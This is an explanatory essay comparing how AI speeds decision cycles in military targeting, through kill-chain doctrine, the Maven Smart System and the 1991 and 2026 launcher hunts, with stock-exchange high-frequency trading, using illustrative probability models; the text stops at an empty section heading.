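# Speed of Decisions in Military Targeting and Stock Trading as AI Accelerates Them

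## What a decision cycle is and how fast each field runs

Armed forces and stock traders both work against opponents who are deciding at the same time. An army that finds an enemy missile launcher has to strike before the crew drives off, and a trading firm that sees a price move has to get its order to the exchange before other firms do. Trading firms have let computers place orders for decades. Armed forces began automating targeting later and more cautiously, but the US military now processes targets with the Maven Smart System, AI-enabled software from Palantir. Other armed forces have their own systems.

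People in both fields want to shorten the time taken by each decision cycle, the repeated sequence of observing, interpreting, choosing and acting. The best-known account comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, who named the four parts observe, orient, decide and act, or OODA for short. Boyd spoke of "operating inside the OODA loop" by the mid-1970s, according to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*. The phrase means finishing each round so quickly that the opponent keeps responding to a situation that has already changed. Boyd was still describing the four steps as a straight line in 1989, though, and sketched the loop only in the early 1990s.

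The diagram of the loop in Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* lists five ingredients of orientation: cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experience, new information, and analysis and synthesis. It labels a decision a "hypothesis" and an action a "test". Orientation also guides action directly, so a practised pilot can act without stopping to choose. Faster sensors therefore speed up only part of the loop, and someone who misunderstands what the sensors show will take the wrong action sooner.

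### The kill chain

The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, in the edition before the May 2026 revision, divides the decision cycle in military targeting into six steps, which airmen call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

In the find step, a drone or satellite following a collection plan detects something that might be a launcher. In the fix step, staff point more sensors at the object, confirm what it is and locate it precisely enough for a weapon to hit. They also estimate how long it will stay exposed. In the track step, they watch it continuously, and if it disappears under a bridge, they may have to fix or even find it again. In the target step, they choose a weapon and an intended effect, estimate the harm to nearby civilians, check the rules of engagement, the law of war and the no-strike list, and then obtain approval. This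 can be the longest step because it has so many requirements. In the engage step, they confirm that the launcher is hostile and send the order to whoever operates the weapon. In the assess step, they determine what the strike did and whether to strike again.

Find, fix and track correspond roughly to Boyd's observing and orienting, target to deciding, and engage to acting, while assessment starts the next round. The steps can overlap. An armed drone may find and fix a target at almost the same time, and staff can look for a suitable weapon while tracking continues. Greatly speeding up one step may therefore shorten the whole chain only a little if another step was causing the delay.

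### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

How long the chain takes depends mostly on whether planners knew of the target in advance. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine for all the US services, divides targeting into two categories, mainly by timing. Deliberate targeting is for targets that planners know about early enough to schedule, and dynamic targeting is for those that emerge or change in importance after the day's operations begin.

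The US Air Force warns against equating deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with moving ones. Planners can schedule aircraft against most mobile targets, and a strike on a fixed target can be dynamic. For example, a building may be watched for weeks but become a target only when a particular person enters it. Planners include the strike in the plan if they learn of the visit in time; otherwise it is dynamic.

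The plan is the air tasking order, which assigns every sortie for a 24-hour period. *Beyond Targeting*, a 2026 study by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the 72 hours that lead up to it. Commanders spend the first 12 hours on objectives and guidance. Developing and ranking targets takes 24 hours, and matching them to weapons, aircraft and crews takes 30, with some overlap between the two. Staff then need 6 hours to write and distribute the order, which leaves 12 before the flying day begins. The study includes a first-hand account of General Tommy Franks repeatedly losing patience during the 2003 invasion of Iraq because he had to wait three or four days to hit a couple of dozen known targets that had suddenly become urgent.

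Dynamic targeting goes through the same checks in far less time. The US Air Force says that staff may have to complete it "in minutes" and suggests that they work on several steps at once. It says this leaves less time to coordinate between units, analyse threats to the aircrew, and work out details such as fuse settings and the direction of attack. According to the US Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026), the May 2026 revision adds requirements on reducing civilian harm and stresses that dynamic targeting is a process and not a type of mission.

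### The order book

A stock exchange has no equivalent of the approval step. It keeps a limit order book, a list of standing offers to buy or sell a share at a stated price or better, and a computer matches incoming orders against the list. Most exchanges rank the offers by price and, where prices are equal, by time of arrival. A book with four offers might look like this:

| Side | Price | Shares | Arrival, in microseconds after 10:00 |
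|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | £5.03 | 400 | 210 |
| Sell | £5.02 | 300 | 350 |
| Buy | £5.00 | 200 | 120 |
| Buy | £5.00 | 500 | 128 |

Suppose someone now sends an order to buy 500 shares at up to £5.03. The exchange ranks offers by price before arrival time, so the buyer gets 300 shares at £5.02 and then 200 at £5.03, even though the £5.02 offer arrived later. Suppose instead that the incoming order is to sell 300 shares at £5.00. Both buyers offer that price, so the exchange fills the earlier order first. That buyer gets all 200 shares it asked for, and the other, whose order arrived eight microseconds (millionths of a second) later, gets 100 of its 500.

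High-frequency trading firms compete for those microseconds. Whenever the exchange reports a trade or a change in the order book, a firm's algorithm recalculates what the share is worth and decides whether to post an offer, at what price and for how many shares. It also decides whether to cancel one of the firm's existing offers or accept another trader's offer that has gone out of date. Accepting outdated offers is called latency arbitrage. No person sees an individual order before the algorithm sends it. People chose the strategy, the shares it may trade and how much money it may risk, perhaps days earlier.

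### Latency, throughput and staffing

Public claims about faster decisions tend to mix up three quantities. Latency is the time from an event to the response. Throughput is the number of decisions or targets handled in a given period. Staffing is the number of people needed to handle them.

In a 2020 exercise by the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, an algorithm picked out an inflatable tank in commercial satellite images, and the system sent the target's data to a Marine missile unit, which hit the tank. Sending the data took 743 minutes. By 2024 it took less than one minute, the corps's deputy commander said in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. Those times cover only this handover and don't include the rest of the kill chain.

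RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a paper from a British defence institute, cites reports of nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours of the US air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. That is about 75 strikes an hour, or one every 48 seconds on average. This rate measures throughput, not how long it took to choose each target. The paper attributes the scale of the operation to data gathered over decades.

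The air tasking order shows that a process can have high latency and still have high throughput. Each order takes 72 to 96 hours to prepare, but staff keep about five at different stages at once, so a new order covering hundreds of targets comes out every day. Dynamic targeting is quick, but commanders hold back only a few aircraft for it, so, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out, it can handle only a small number of targets.

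The most quoted number about military AI concerns staffing. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reported that the XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven, had matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell with roughly 20 people, where the earlier cell had more than 2,000 staff. The true saving may be smaller than a hundredfold, because the 20 are the members of the cell, while the 2,000 appear to include people who supported the earlier cell from outside. A smaller staff also does not by itself mean that a cell makes decisions faster.

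Probasco also reported that army leaders hoped firing units would one day make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. Charles Fitchew, writing for Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, converted this into a decision every 3.6 seconds. That is the average time between completed decisions, and each can take much longer because many can be in progress at once. If each took ten minutes, about 167 would be under way at any moment. The human time available for each decision is more informative. If a team of 20 reached 1,000 decisions an hour, it would have 72 seconds of one person's attention for each, and less per reviewer if several people had to look at the same target.

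Fitchew suggests that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, seemingly confirmed that the goal was met. Cooper said that AI tools could cut processes that take hours, and sometimes days, to seconds. His remark is about the latency of unnamed processes and doesn't include a number of decisions per hour.

### The timescales compared

The figures for stock exchanges come from *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021), which uses 2.2 billion messages sent between trading firms and the London Stock Exchange over 43 days in 2015. Ordinary market data record only successful orders, but these messages also include failed attempts, so they show who lost a race to trade or cancel, and by how much. The average race lasted 79 microseconds, and the most common length was 5 to 10 microseconds, according to the summary in the NBER's *The Race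 to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021).

According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain* (2026), artillery using manual coordination could take 15 to 20 minutes or longer to open fire after an observer detected a target. The air-defence row below is a calculation. A ship's radar might detect a low-flying missile 27 kilometres away, when it comes over the horizon. The missile would then reach the ship in 90 seconds at 300 metres a second, or in about 40 seconds at 680 metres a second.

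| What happens | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Race between trading firms at an exchange | 79 microseconds on average; most often 5–10 | NBER, London data from 2015 |
| Person presses a button on seeing an expected signal | About a quarter of a second | Common textbook value |
| Ship defends itself against a low-flying missile | 40–90 seconds | Distance divided by speed, as above |
| Staff complete the targeting for a dynamic strike, approval included | Minutes, when the target is fleeting | US Air Force |
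| Observer and gunners arrange artillery fire by hand | 15–20 minutes or more | Ministry of Defence of Ukraine |
| Planners prepare a scheduled air strike | 72–96 hours | US Air Force; Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give 72 |

The rows measure different kinds of intervals. A race at the exchange runs from the first message that succeeds to the first that fails, so its length shows only how far ahead the winner was. A firm's full response to news takes longer. The air-defence time is the most a crew could have, before subtracting the interceptor's flight time. These differences don't matter much because the gaps between the times are so wide. More than 3,000 average races would fit into the quarter of a second that a person needs to press a button, and preparing a scheduled strike takes about three billion times as long as a race.

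### Where people come in

The length of a decision cycle largely determines what people can do in it. A system with a human in the loop waits for a person to approve each action, while one with a human on the loop acts by itself as a person watches and can step in. People can also set rules in advance and let the machine apply them, with no chance to reconsider any single case.

Armed forces normally keep a human in the loop for strikes. Cooper promised in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in a post that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote, and the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine describes the same principle. Who approves a strike, and when, varies. A joint force commander approves a day's scheduled missions in advance, and authority to engage then passes to the crews flying them. For a dynamic strike, US Air Force doctrine would give the authority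 to whichever command post has the best information about the situation, and the crew may need clearance from a controller before attacking. Certain sensitive targets need approval from above the joint force commander. These rules don't guarantee that the person approving has examined the case closely, and people are prone to automation bias, the habit of following a machine's advice even when it is wrong.

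In high-frequency trading, nobody could approve orders one by one and still compete. Traders instead set limits beforehand, such as the largest order an algorithm may send, the largest holding it may build up and the loss at which it must stop. They then supervise the algorithm and can switch it off. They are on the loop for the strategy as a whole, but each order goes out under preset rules, and a trader who notices a bad order can only prevent later ones.

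Air defence is the part of warfare that most resembles automated stock trading. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the US military fielded the Patriot and Aegis systems in the 1980s with software that can engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators have switched that mode on. The operators therefore make their decision when they switch the mode on, before a missile arrives.

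## Why armed forces want to strike sooner, and when speed gains nothing

A crew defending a ship against a missile must act before it arrives. An attacker's deadline depends on how long the target stays in place. The academics Craig Jones and Helen Kinsella write in CNA's *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military 'kill chains'* that in the Second World War, turning reconnaissance photographs into a finished target file could take weeks or months. That was often soon enough to strike a factory, which could not move. The US Air Force began measuring the time in minutes after the Gulf War of 1991, in which it could not stop Iraq from firing Scud missiles from mobile launchers.

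### The Scud hunt

The Scuds were too inaccurate to do much military damage, but Saddam Hussein fired many of them at Israel, and coalition leaders feared that if Israel hit back, Arab states would leave the US-led alliance. *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets*, a 2001 study from the US research organisation RAND, describes the hunt that followed. Soviet crews had needed up to 90 minutes to set up and fire a Scud. Iraqi crews had cut that to under half an hour, and coalition planners didn't know it. The crews hid under road bridges and set out convincing decoys. The fixed launch sites that aircraft bombed on the first night were also decoys.

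Commanders could not find launchers before they fired, so they kept aircraft circling over two stretches of desert to catch them afterwards. British special forces searched on the ground, but aircraft took at least 50 minutes to bomb a target the soldiers had found. Delay makes a launcher harder to find again because the area to search grows with the square of the time. A launcher driving at 48 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 8 kilometres after ten minutes, a circle of about 200 square kilometres. After twenty minutes the circle covers about 800 square kilometres.

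Air Force officers concluded that they had been too slow. In the US Air Force's *Warfighting integration, cyberspace expands service's reach*, General Peterson recalls that radar showed the Scuds but the information didn't reach a commander fast enough for anyone to authorise an attack. RAND's figures suggest that the problem was identifying the launchers. Aircrews saw mobile launchers on 42 occasions but could pick them out well enough to release weapons on only eight. On the other 34, the aircraft were already overhead, but a launcher looked almost the same as a lorry on their sensors, so faster approval would not have helped.

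The official survey of the air war found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed a single mobile launcher, and UN inspectors later counted between 10 and 19 still in Iraqi hands, depending on the source. Defenders of the hunt replied that it had kept the launcher crews moving and made them fire less. The launch figures give this some support, since Iraq fired 33 of its 88 missiles in the first week and the other 55 over the rest of the war. But Dick Cheney, then the defence secretary, wrote in the Pentagon's study of the war that "mobile missile targeting and destruction are difficult and costly", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

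### Single-digit minutes

In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force's chief of staff, predicted that it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything that moved on Earth. The service later added "engage" and "assess", completing the six-step kill chain. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) reports that in February 2000 General John Jumper, then head of Air Combat Command, set a goal of "single-digit minutes" from the order to scan an area to bombs on the target.

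The fastest targeting chain in the Kosovo war of 1999 took 12 minutes. A U-2 spy plane sent its pictures to California for analysis, the analysts passed them to a command centre in Italy, and staff there directed an aircraft already circling near the target. Peterson gives 4.5 hours for a similar chain, but that one included an extra stop in Nebraska and a fighter that had not yet left its base in Italy. Neither figure includes the time needed for political approval. More than a dozen allied governments voted on possible targets, and approval took 14 days on average, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* (2003).

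Simple equipment cut some delays. Major General Daniel Leaf took part in two training flights with similar tasks. On the first, British Harrier pilots followed spoken directions from landmark to landmark and needed about ten minutes to find the target. On the second, F-16 pilots received the target's location over a basic data link and had it in sight in less than a minute. Leaf also pointed out that if an aircraft is 20 minutes away from a target, no data link can get it there in nine minutes.

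Jumper addressed the problem of distance by arming the Predator, a surveillance drone that could watch a place for hours. In November 2002 the CIA used an armed Predator to kill Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harithi, al-Qaeda's leader in Yemen. In *Time-Critical Targeting*, Marzolf calls the general method reactive, meaning that a sensor detects the target and an aircraft waiting nearby then attacks it.

By 2002 Jumper could say, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *War and Transformation*, that the Air Force was doing this "in minutes, not hours or days". Such claims are hard to compare because people start and stop timing at different points. Jumper's goal from 2000 counted the time until the bombs landed. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Sensor to Shooter*, also from 2002, the ten minutes end when a shooter locks on to the target, which leaves out the weapon's flight time.

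*It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) describes a bomber that hit a Baghdad neighbourhood on 7 April 2003, 12 minutes after controllers rerouted it. But the reported sighting of Saddam Hussein that prompted the strike was almost an hour old by then, and Saddam survived. Benitez adds that newer weapons can lengthen the time from sighting to strike again, because aircraft facing strong air defences have to fire from far away, and a cruise missile needs about 20 minutes to fly 200 miles.

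Under current US Air Force doctrine, speed comes mainly from preparation. Before anyone has found a target, planners put armed aircraft on call, work out where targets are likely to appear and set priorities. The doctrine also warns that staff who lose sight of the commander's aims can slip into "blind target servicing", striking one target after another without a strategy.

### Launchers again, in 2026

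US and Israeli forces hunted mobile launchers again over Iran. According to The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews* (2026), crews did as much as possible inside mountain tunnels, where they loaded the missile and its flight data and completed a checklist that took an hour or more. They could then set up and fire in as little as ten minutes from a prepared site, but might need 30 minutes more on a roadside. Drones watched the tunnel entrances, and aircraft caught some launchers as they came out. The attackers also collapsed some entrances, apparently to push crews towards the ones being watched.

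The United States said that Iranian launches fell by almost 90% in four days. The news site Hvylya quotes Fabian Hoffmann, a missile expert at the Oslo Nuclear Project, who attributes the drop to prewar intelligence on bases and dispersal routes and to a presumably large number of drones flying almost unopposed. Both helped to find and identify launchers, which aircrews had failed to do in 1991.

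### A model of a fleeting target

A simple model shows how much a delay costs. Its numbers are an illustration and do not come from any war. Suppose a target stays put for a random time with mean τ, and is equally likely to leave in any given minute, however long it has already stayed. The time then follows an exponential distribution, and the chance that the target is still there after a delay T is

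e^(−T/τ)

For a launcher, let τ be 30 minutes. After an hour's delay, the chance is e^(−60/30) = e^(−2), or about 14%. For a building, let τ be ten years.

| Delay before the strike | Launcher still there | Building still there |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 14% | More than 99.99% |
| 10 minutes | 72% | More than 99.99% |
| 1 minute | 97% | More than 99.99% |

Cutting the delay from an hour to ten minutes makes the launcher about five times as likely to still be there when the strike arrives. Cutting it again, from ten minutes to one, raises the chance by only about a third. Neither cut makes a meaningful difference for a strike on the building itself. But speed does matter when the attacker is targeting a particular person inside, as in Baghdad in 2003, because that person may leave.

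Real launchers don't leave at random times. If a crew needs ten minutes to fire, the attacker has something closer to a fixed deadline, because a strike must land within those ten minutes to prevent the launch. With a fixed deadline, working faster has no value until it brings the strike inside the window, and any further speed adds little.

### What a five-minute check is worth

Staff can also use the time saved to check that the target is the right one. Suppose they have identified a vehicle as a launcher and are right 90% of the time, and that five more minutes of checking would raise this to 98%. Suppose also that a correct strike is worth 1, a wrongful strike is worth −C, and any vehicle, launcher or not, may drive off during the check, in which case nobody fires.

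Striking at once is worth, on average,

0.90 × 1 − 0.10 × C = 0.90 − 0.10C

The chance that the vehicle is still there after five minutes is e^(−5/30), or about 0.846. Checking first is therefore worth

0.846 × (0.98 − 0.02C) = 0.830 − 0.017C

The check is worth making when the second value is larger than the first. This happens when 0.083C is more than 0.070, so C must be more than about 0.85. The time staff have already spent makes no difference, because it reduces both values in the same proportion.

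For a building, the factor of 0.846 becomes 1, and the comparison is between 0.98 − 0.02C with the check and 0.90 − 0.10C without it. The first is larger whenever C is zero or more, so the check is always the better choice.

A C of 0.85 means that hitting the wrong vehicle does slightly less harm than hitting a launcher does good. A commander who thinks a wrongful strike is at least as bad as a correct one is good should therefore wait the five minutes, even for a launcher that moves every half hour. If the mean stay is only ten minutes, the check is worthwhile only if C exceeds about 3.5. Once C passes 9, an unchecked strike does more harm than good on average, and a commander with no time to check should not fire.

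The model leaves out what the launcher may do in those five minutes. If it is about to fire at a city, waiting risks an attack on the city as well as the loss of the target, so the threshold rises.

A faster kill chain can leave time for a check, though. Suppose a launcher stays in place for 30 minutes on average, C is 2, and the kill chain takes 15 minutes with no check. An attempt is then worth about 0.42. If new software cuts the chain to five minutes and staff strike at once, the value rises to 0.59. If they use five of the ten minutes saved for the check, it rises to 0.67.

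All of this assumes that a check can find the error. Approval in the Kosovo war took two weeks on average, yet NATO still bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list that bombing among the mistakes that large staffs and rigorous procedures failed to prevent. In February 2026, a missile hit another fixed target, a school in Minab, Iran. A preliminary US investigation blamed outdated intelligence, according to Vision of Humanity.

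### The case for tempo

Fleeting targets are the clearest reason to strike quickly, and the model supports this reason within limits. A closely related reason is to protect one's own side. A launcher that survives can reload and fire again, so destroying it early may save lives. Iran fired as many as 165 ballistic missiles at the United Arab Emirates on the first day of the war and seven on the following Thursday. The Irish Times wrote that attacks on launchers almost certainly contributed to that fall. Iran may also have been saving missiles.

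A more ambitious argument, from overload, is that an opponent who takes many blows at once cannot respond sensibly to any of them. Boyd had this effect in mind when he spoke of operating inside an enemy's loop. Vision of Humanity describes the Iran war as opening this way, with simultaneous strikes on leaders and large missile barrages that might have taken weeks to unfold in earlier wars. US Central Command counted 1,000 targets hit on the first day and more than 13,000 by 9 April. But overload depends more on how many targets a force can hit in a given time than on how quickly it can hit each one after finding it, so it is a weaker argument for shortening the kill chain.

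### Whether faster cycles win wars

Sceptics accept that a quick strike can destroy a launcher, but they doubt that quick strikes add up to victory, because an opponent can arrange to need very little of whatever the strikes destroy. The RAND study gives an example from the Vietnam War. US aircraft flew up to 450 sorties a day against the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the supply route through Laos, and in 1969 reconnaissance teams on the ground called in 1,016 air strikes. By one estimate, North Vietnam's forces in the south needed only 15 lorries a day to get through. Faster strikes would have destroyed more lorries, but 15 a day would almost certainly still have arrived.

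The defence analysts Amos Fox and Franz-Stefan Gady made a similar argument about Iran in a *Foreign Policy* article that Hvylya summarises. In their view, the number of launchers destroyed mattered less than the number of interceptors the attackers had left, because Iran was trying to exhaust its enemies' air defences. Iran fired more than 1,200 missiles and drones in the first 48 hours.

Later intelligence partly supports the sceptics. The Irish Times' *US intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026) reports classified assessments from May that Iran still had about 70% of its mobile launchers and a similar share of its missiles. The White House rejected those assessments. In November, US officials estimated that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, more than half its pre-war total, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war,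 US intelligence says*.

These figures fit badly with the claims made during the fighting. By early March, Israel said it had destroyed more than 300 launchers, and analysts thought 100 to 200 might remain, which would mean Iran had lost 60% or more. If 300 were only 30% of the force, Iran would have started with 1,000. Crews may have dug out or repaired launchers in the meantime, or some of the 300 may have been decoys, as in 1991. Either way, the hunt did far more to suppress Iranian fire in the first week than to remove Iran's ability to fire later.

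Boyd's defenders think much of this criticism applies to a simplified version of his theory. Frans Osinga's *Science, Strategy and War* (2007), a book-length study of Boyd's ideas, argues that the popular version, in which the side with the faster loop wins, leaves out most of the theory. Orientation is at the centre of Boyd's diagram, and the aim is to keep one's own picture of events accurate while distorting the opponent's.

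The Scud hunt fits this reading fairly well. The coalition had better sensors, the aircraft and control of the sky. Iraq had decoys, hiding places and a launch drill that took a third of the time its enemies believed. Iraq kept firing because the coalition misread what it saw, and a faster loop would have sent the bombers to the decoys sooner. If any victory can count as a victory of orientation, though, the theory is hard to test and gives a commander little help in deciding whether to spend money on faster data links or better analysts.

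### The fear of being slower

Each side's speed also shortens the time available to the other. Iraqi crews cut their launch drill to less than 30 minutes, and the US Air Force responded with a goal of under ten minutes. Iranian crews learned to fire within ten minutes of reaching a prepared site, so their enemies put drones over the tunnel exits. Each step was a reasonable response to the one before it. Stock traders compete even more directly on speed, since an order that arrives second may get nothing.

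A race can also start from fear alone. Suppose two armed forces must each decide whether to keep a check that slows their strikes. A force loses 2 points through mistakes if it drops the check, gains 1 if it is faster than its rival, and loses 4 if it is slower. These numbers are again only illustrative.

| | Rival keeps the check | Rival drops the check |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the check | 0 | −4 |
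| Drop the check | 1 − 2 = −1 | −2 |

If each side is sure that the other will keep the check, both keep it. But if one side thinks there is a probability q that its rival has dropped the check, keeping it is worth −4q on average and dropping it is worth −1 − q, so dropping is better when q is more than one third. Both sides can therefore end up at −2 when both would have preferred 0, even if neither wanted an advantage. An army can photograph its rival's launchers but not the rival's approval procedure, so it has to guess q.

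Public statements are a reason to raise the guess. The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026), the renamed US defence department, issued in January calls military AI a race in which "speed wins" and says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment presumably means how closely an AI system does what its users intend). Elise Annett, writing for the US National Defense University, expects speed and skill in decision-making to prove decisive, and notes that this emphasis leaves less room for norms shared between countries. Alex Karp argues that adversaries will not stop to debate the dangers. Karp may be right, but his company, Palantir, sells the Maven Smart System and earns money when governments accept this argument.

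Much of the speed in the strategy has little to do with fleeting targets. The strategy calls for the newest AI models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, and it has officials rank AI projects by speed and impact every month. A rival's progress may make those deadlines sensible, but they don't depend on how soon a target such as a missile launcher will move. Neither does the goal of a European general who told RUSI of a wish to identify 3,000 targets a day, or one every 29 seconds around the clock.

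## How AI shortens the targeting process

Analysts must collect evidence about a target before anyone can decide whether to strike it. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven Smart System, recalls that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. His estimate appears in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute. If the estimate is roughly right, software could save a lot of time just by putting the data in one place, without rushing anyone's judgement.

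### One target through Maven

To help find a target such as a mobile missile launcher, Maven receives satellite pictures, drone video, radar data, intercepted signals and written reports. US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has risen significantly since. No staff could look through all of it. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, said that one analyst would need 85 years to review the pictures its satellites took in a day.

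Computer-vision models, trained on labelled images to recognise certain kinds of object, scan the pictures first. When a model detects something that resembles a launcher, a yellow box appears around it on the analyst's screen. The map also outlines friendly forces and protected sites, such as schools and hospitals, in blue. These outlines depend on accurate records, and US records for the school in Minab were out of date.

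The analyst accepts or rejects the label and can open radar or signals data for the same spot without leaving the map. Before Maven, analysts had to look up this data in several disconnected systems, and sometimes worked from printouts made at terminals in different places.

If the launcher still looks genuine, staff check that it is a lawful target and decide how urgent it is. Maven ranks the aircraft, missiles and guns that could hit the launcher, and shows each one's time to strike, distance and fuel needs. It can also suggest munitions and a line of attack, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Staff send the strike request up the chain of command in the same software, and an officer with the authority approves or refuses it. A user then orders the strike and watches the result through a drone or satellite. Maven can go through the damage reports and produce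 a new target list within minutes.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to need eight or nine systems, with people "literally moving detections left and right" between them. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that by September the Pentagon's AI chief was putting the number at "six, eight, ten". Staff save time with each system they no longer have to copy data into. The XVIII Airborne Corps made this kind of saving when it cut the time needed to send a target's data to a missile unit from 743 minutes to less than one. Maven can also shorten the flight time a little by helping staff choose a closer aircraft or missile.

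AI has also changed what people do in targeting. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson describes the change in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), an interview about her book *Project Maven*. The developers' own version of the decision cycle had people at six points. With Maven, computers were taking over at three of them, and at one the person was becoming a supervisor. A commander still made the final decision to strike. Manson reported this in 2023 and 2024, before language models became part of the system, so people may do less of the work now.

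In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make Maven a programme of record, which brings stable long-term funding, according to The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*. CSIS estimates that the system has about 80,000 users, based on a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's statement that the user base doubles every six months.

### What language models add

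A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, works mainly with text. In November 2024, Palantir announced that it would bring Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, to the government's classified networks. Claude became the language model inside Maven.

Users can ask such a model questions in ordinary English about documents they have uploaded. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told Manson that the models can help analysts interpret what an enemy intends and work out possible responses. They can also search thousands of computer-vision detections for patterns over time. In the case of the launcher, a model might detect that similar lorries had left the same tunnel on four nights out of seven. Commanders can ask for a list of all radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance. Palantir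 also uses a language model to help process requests to share intelligence with allies, a procedure CSIS calls notoriously slow.

Accounts differ on whether language models find targets. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that they don't find targets through computer vision, but speed up the steps that lead to a decision. The BBC's sources went further, saying that Claude and other language models received data from Maven and helped to identify potential targets, according to *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a summary of the BBC report by the Polish broadcaster TVN24. The two accounts can both be true, because a model that never examines a picture can still select which 20 of several thousand detections an officer sees first, and those are the most likely to become targets.

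The BBC's sources also said the models helped prepare one-page reports for superiors. A good summary saves a senior officer a lot of reading, but the officer can't tell what it left out without going back to the data it was meant to replace.

Claude is no longer part of Maven. Anthropic refused to accept a contract allowing "any lawful use" of its models, because it wanted to keep its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, the day before the Iran war began, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Anthropic's products. On 25 September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The Pentagon missed Hegseth's deadline and announced on 5 October that it had stopped. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI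 tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, which carries the BBC report, cites several people who say that the military was still using Claude a week before the announcement and that its uses included operations against Iran.

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, listed the replacements for Anthropic's AI on 11 October. Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* that the Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models (ones that anybody can download and run) such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Developers choose the model for each application they build, so Maven no longer relies on a single language model.

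Sankar also said that the switch had no operational impact, but Palantir has an obvious interest in saying so, and there are reasons to doubt it. In March, CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* reported that Palantir had built many of Maven's prompts and workflows with Claude and would have to rebuild parts of the software. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University and former defence official, told the BBC that the delay showed such models "are not just plug and play". Different models can respond differently to the same instructions, so a gain that staff measured with Claude may not carry over to the models that replace it.

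The Pentagon wants the models to do more. Its Agent Network project is meant to put AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with little supervision, into command systems such as Maven, according to the Revolving Door Project, a US watchdog group.

### How often the detections are right

The Maven team sent its first algorithms to special operations forces in Somalia in 2017, and the operators disconnected them. The software judged each video frame separately, so the boxes it drew around objects flickered on and off and distracted viewers. Later, during a live raid, an algorithm spotted someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. Even then, more than half of the detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book.

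Press reports in 2024 put Maven's accuracy at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures are old for this technology. CSIS writes that Maven has improved dramatically since the corps's exercises in 2023 and 2024, but gives no newer detection rate.

Accuracy depends on where the software is used, so a single percentage would be misleading. Manson says that in early 2022 the algorithms weren't ready for snow or for tanks in Ukraine, and that developers retrained them overnight on pictures of the Russian column heading for Kyiv. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed that a change in the weather had made an algorithm worse and worked with its developers to improve it. *The world this wiki*, a less reliable source that draws on Manson's book, reports a larger drop for models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan but 30% in the Philippines, where the background behind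 people was jungle instead of dust.

The meaning of a percentage also depends on which mistakes it includes, because a model can miss a real launcher or mistake a lorry for one. The same wiki reports that Maven was still producing about ten false detections per square kilometre long after it reached Ukraine. A launcher that left its firing site ten minutes ago could be anywhere in a circle of about 200 square kilometres. If that figure for false detections is right, the circle would contain some 2,000 of them, and an analyst who dismissed one every five seconds would need two hours and 47 minutes to get through them.

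In practice, staff would use other data to narrow the search, for instance by ignoring every box with no matching radar or radio signal. But the example shows why faster detection does not always lead to a faster decision. If the software raises too many false alarms, analysts spend the time they once spent searching pictures on rejecting boxes.

### What the headline numbers measure

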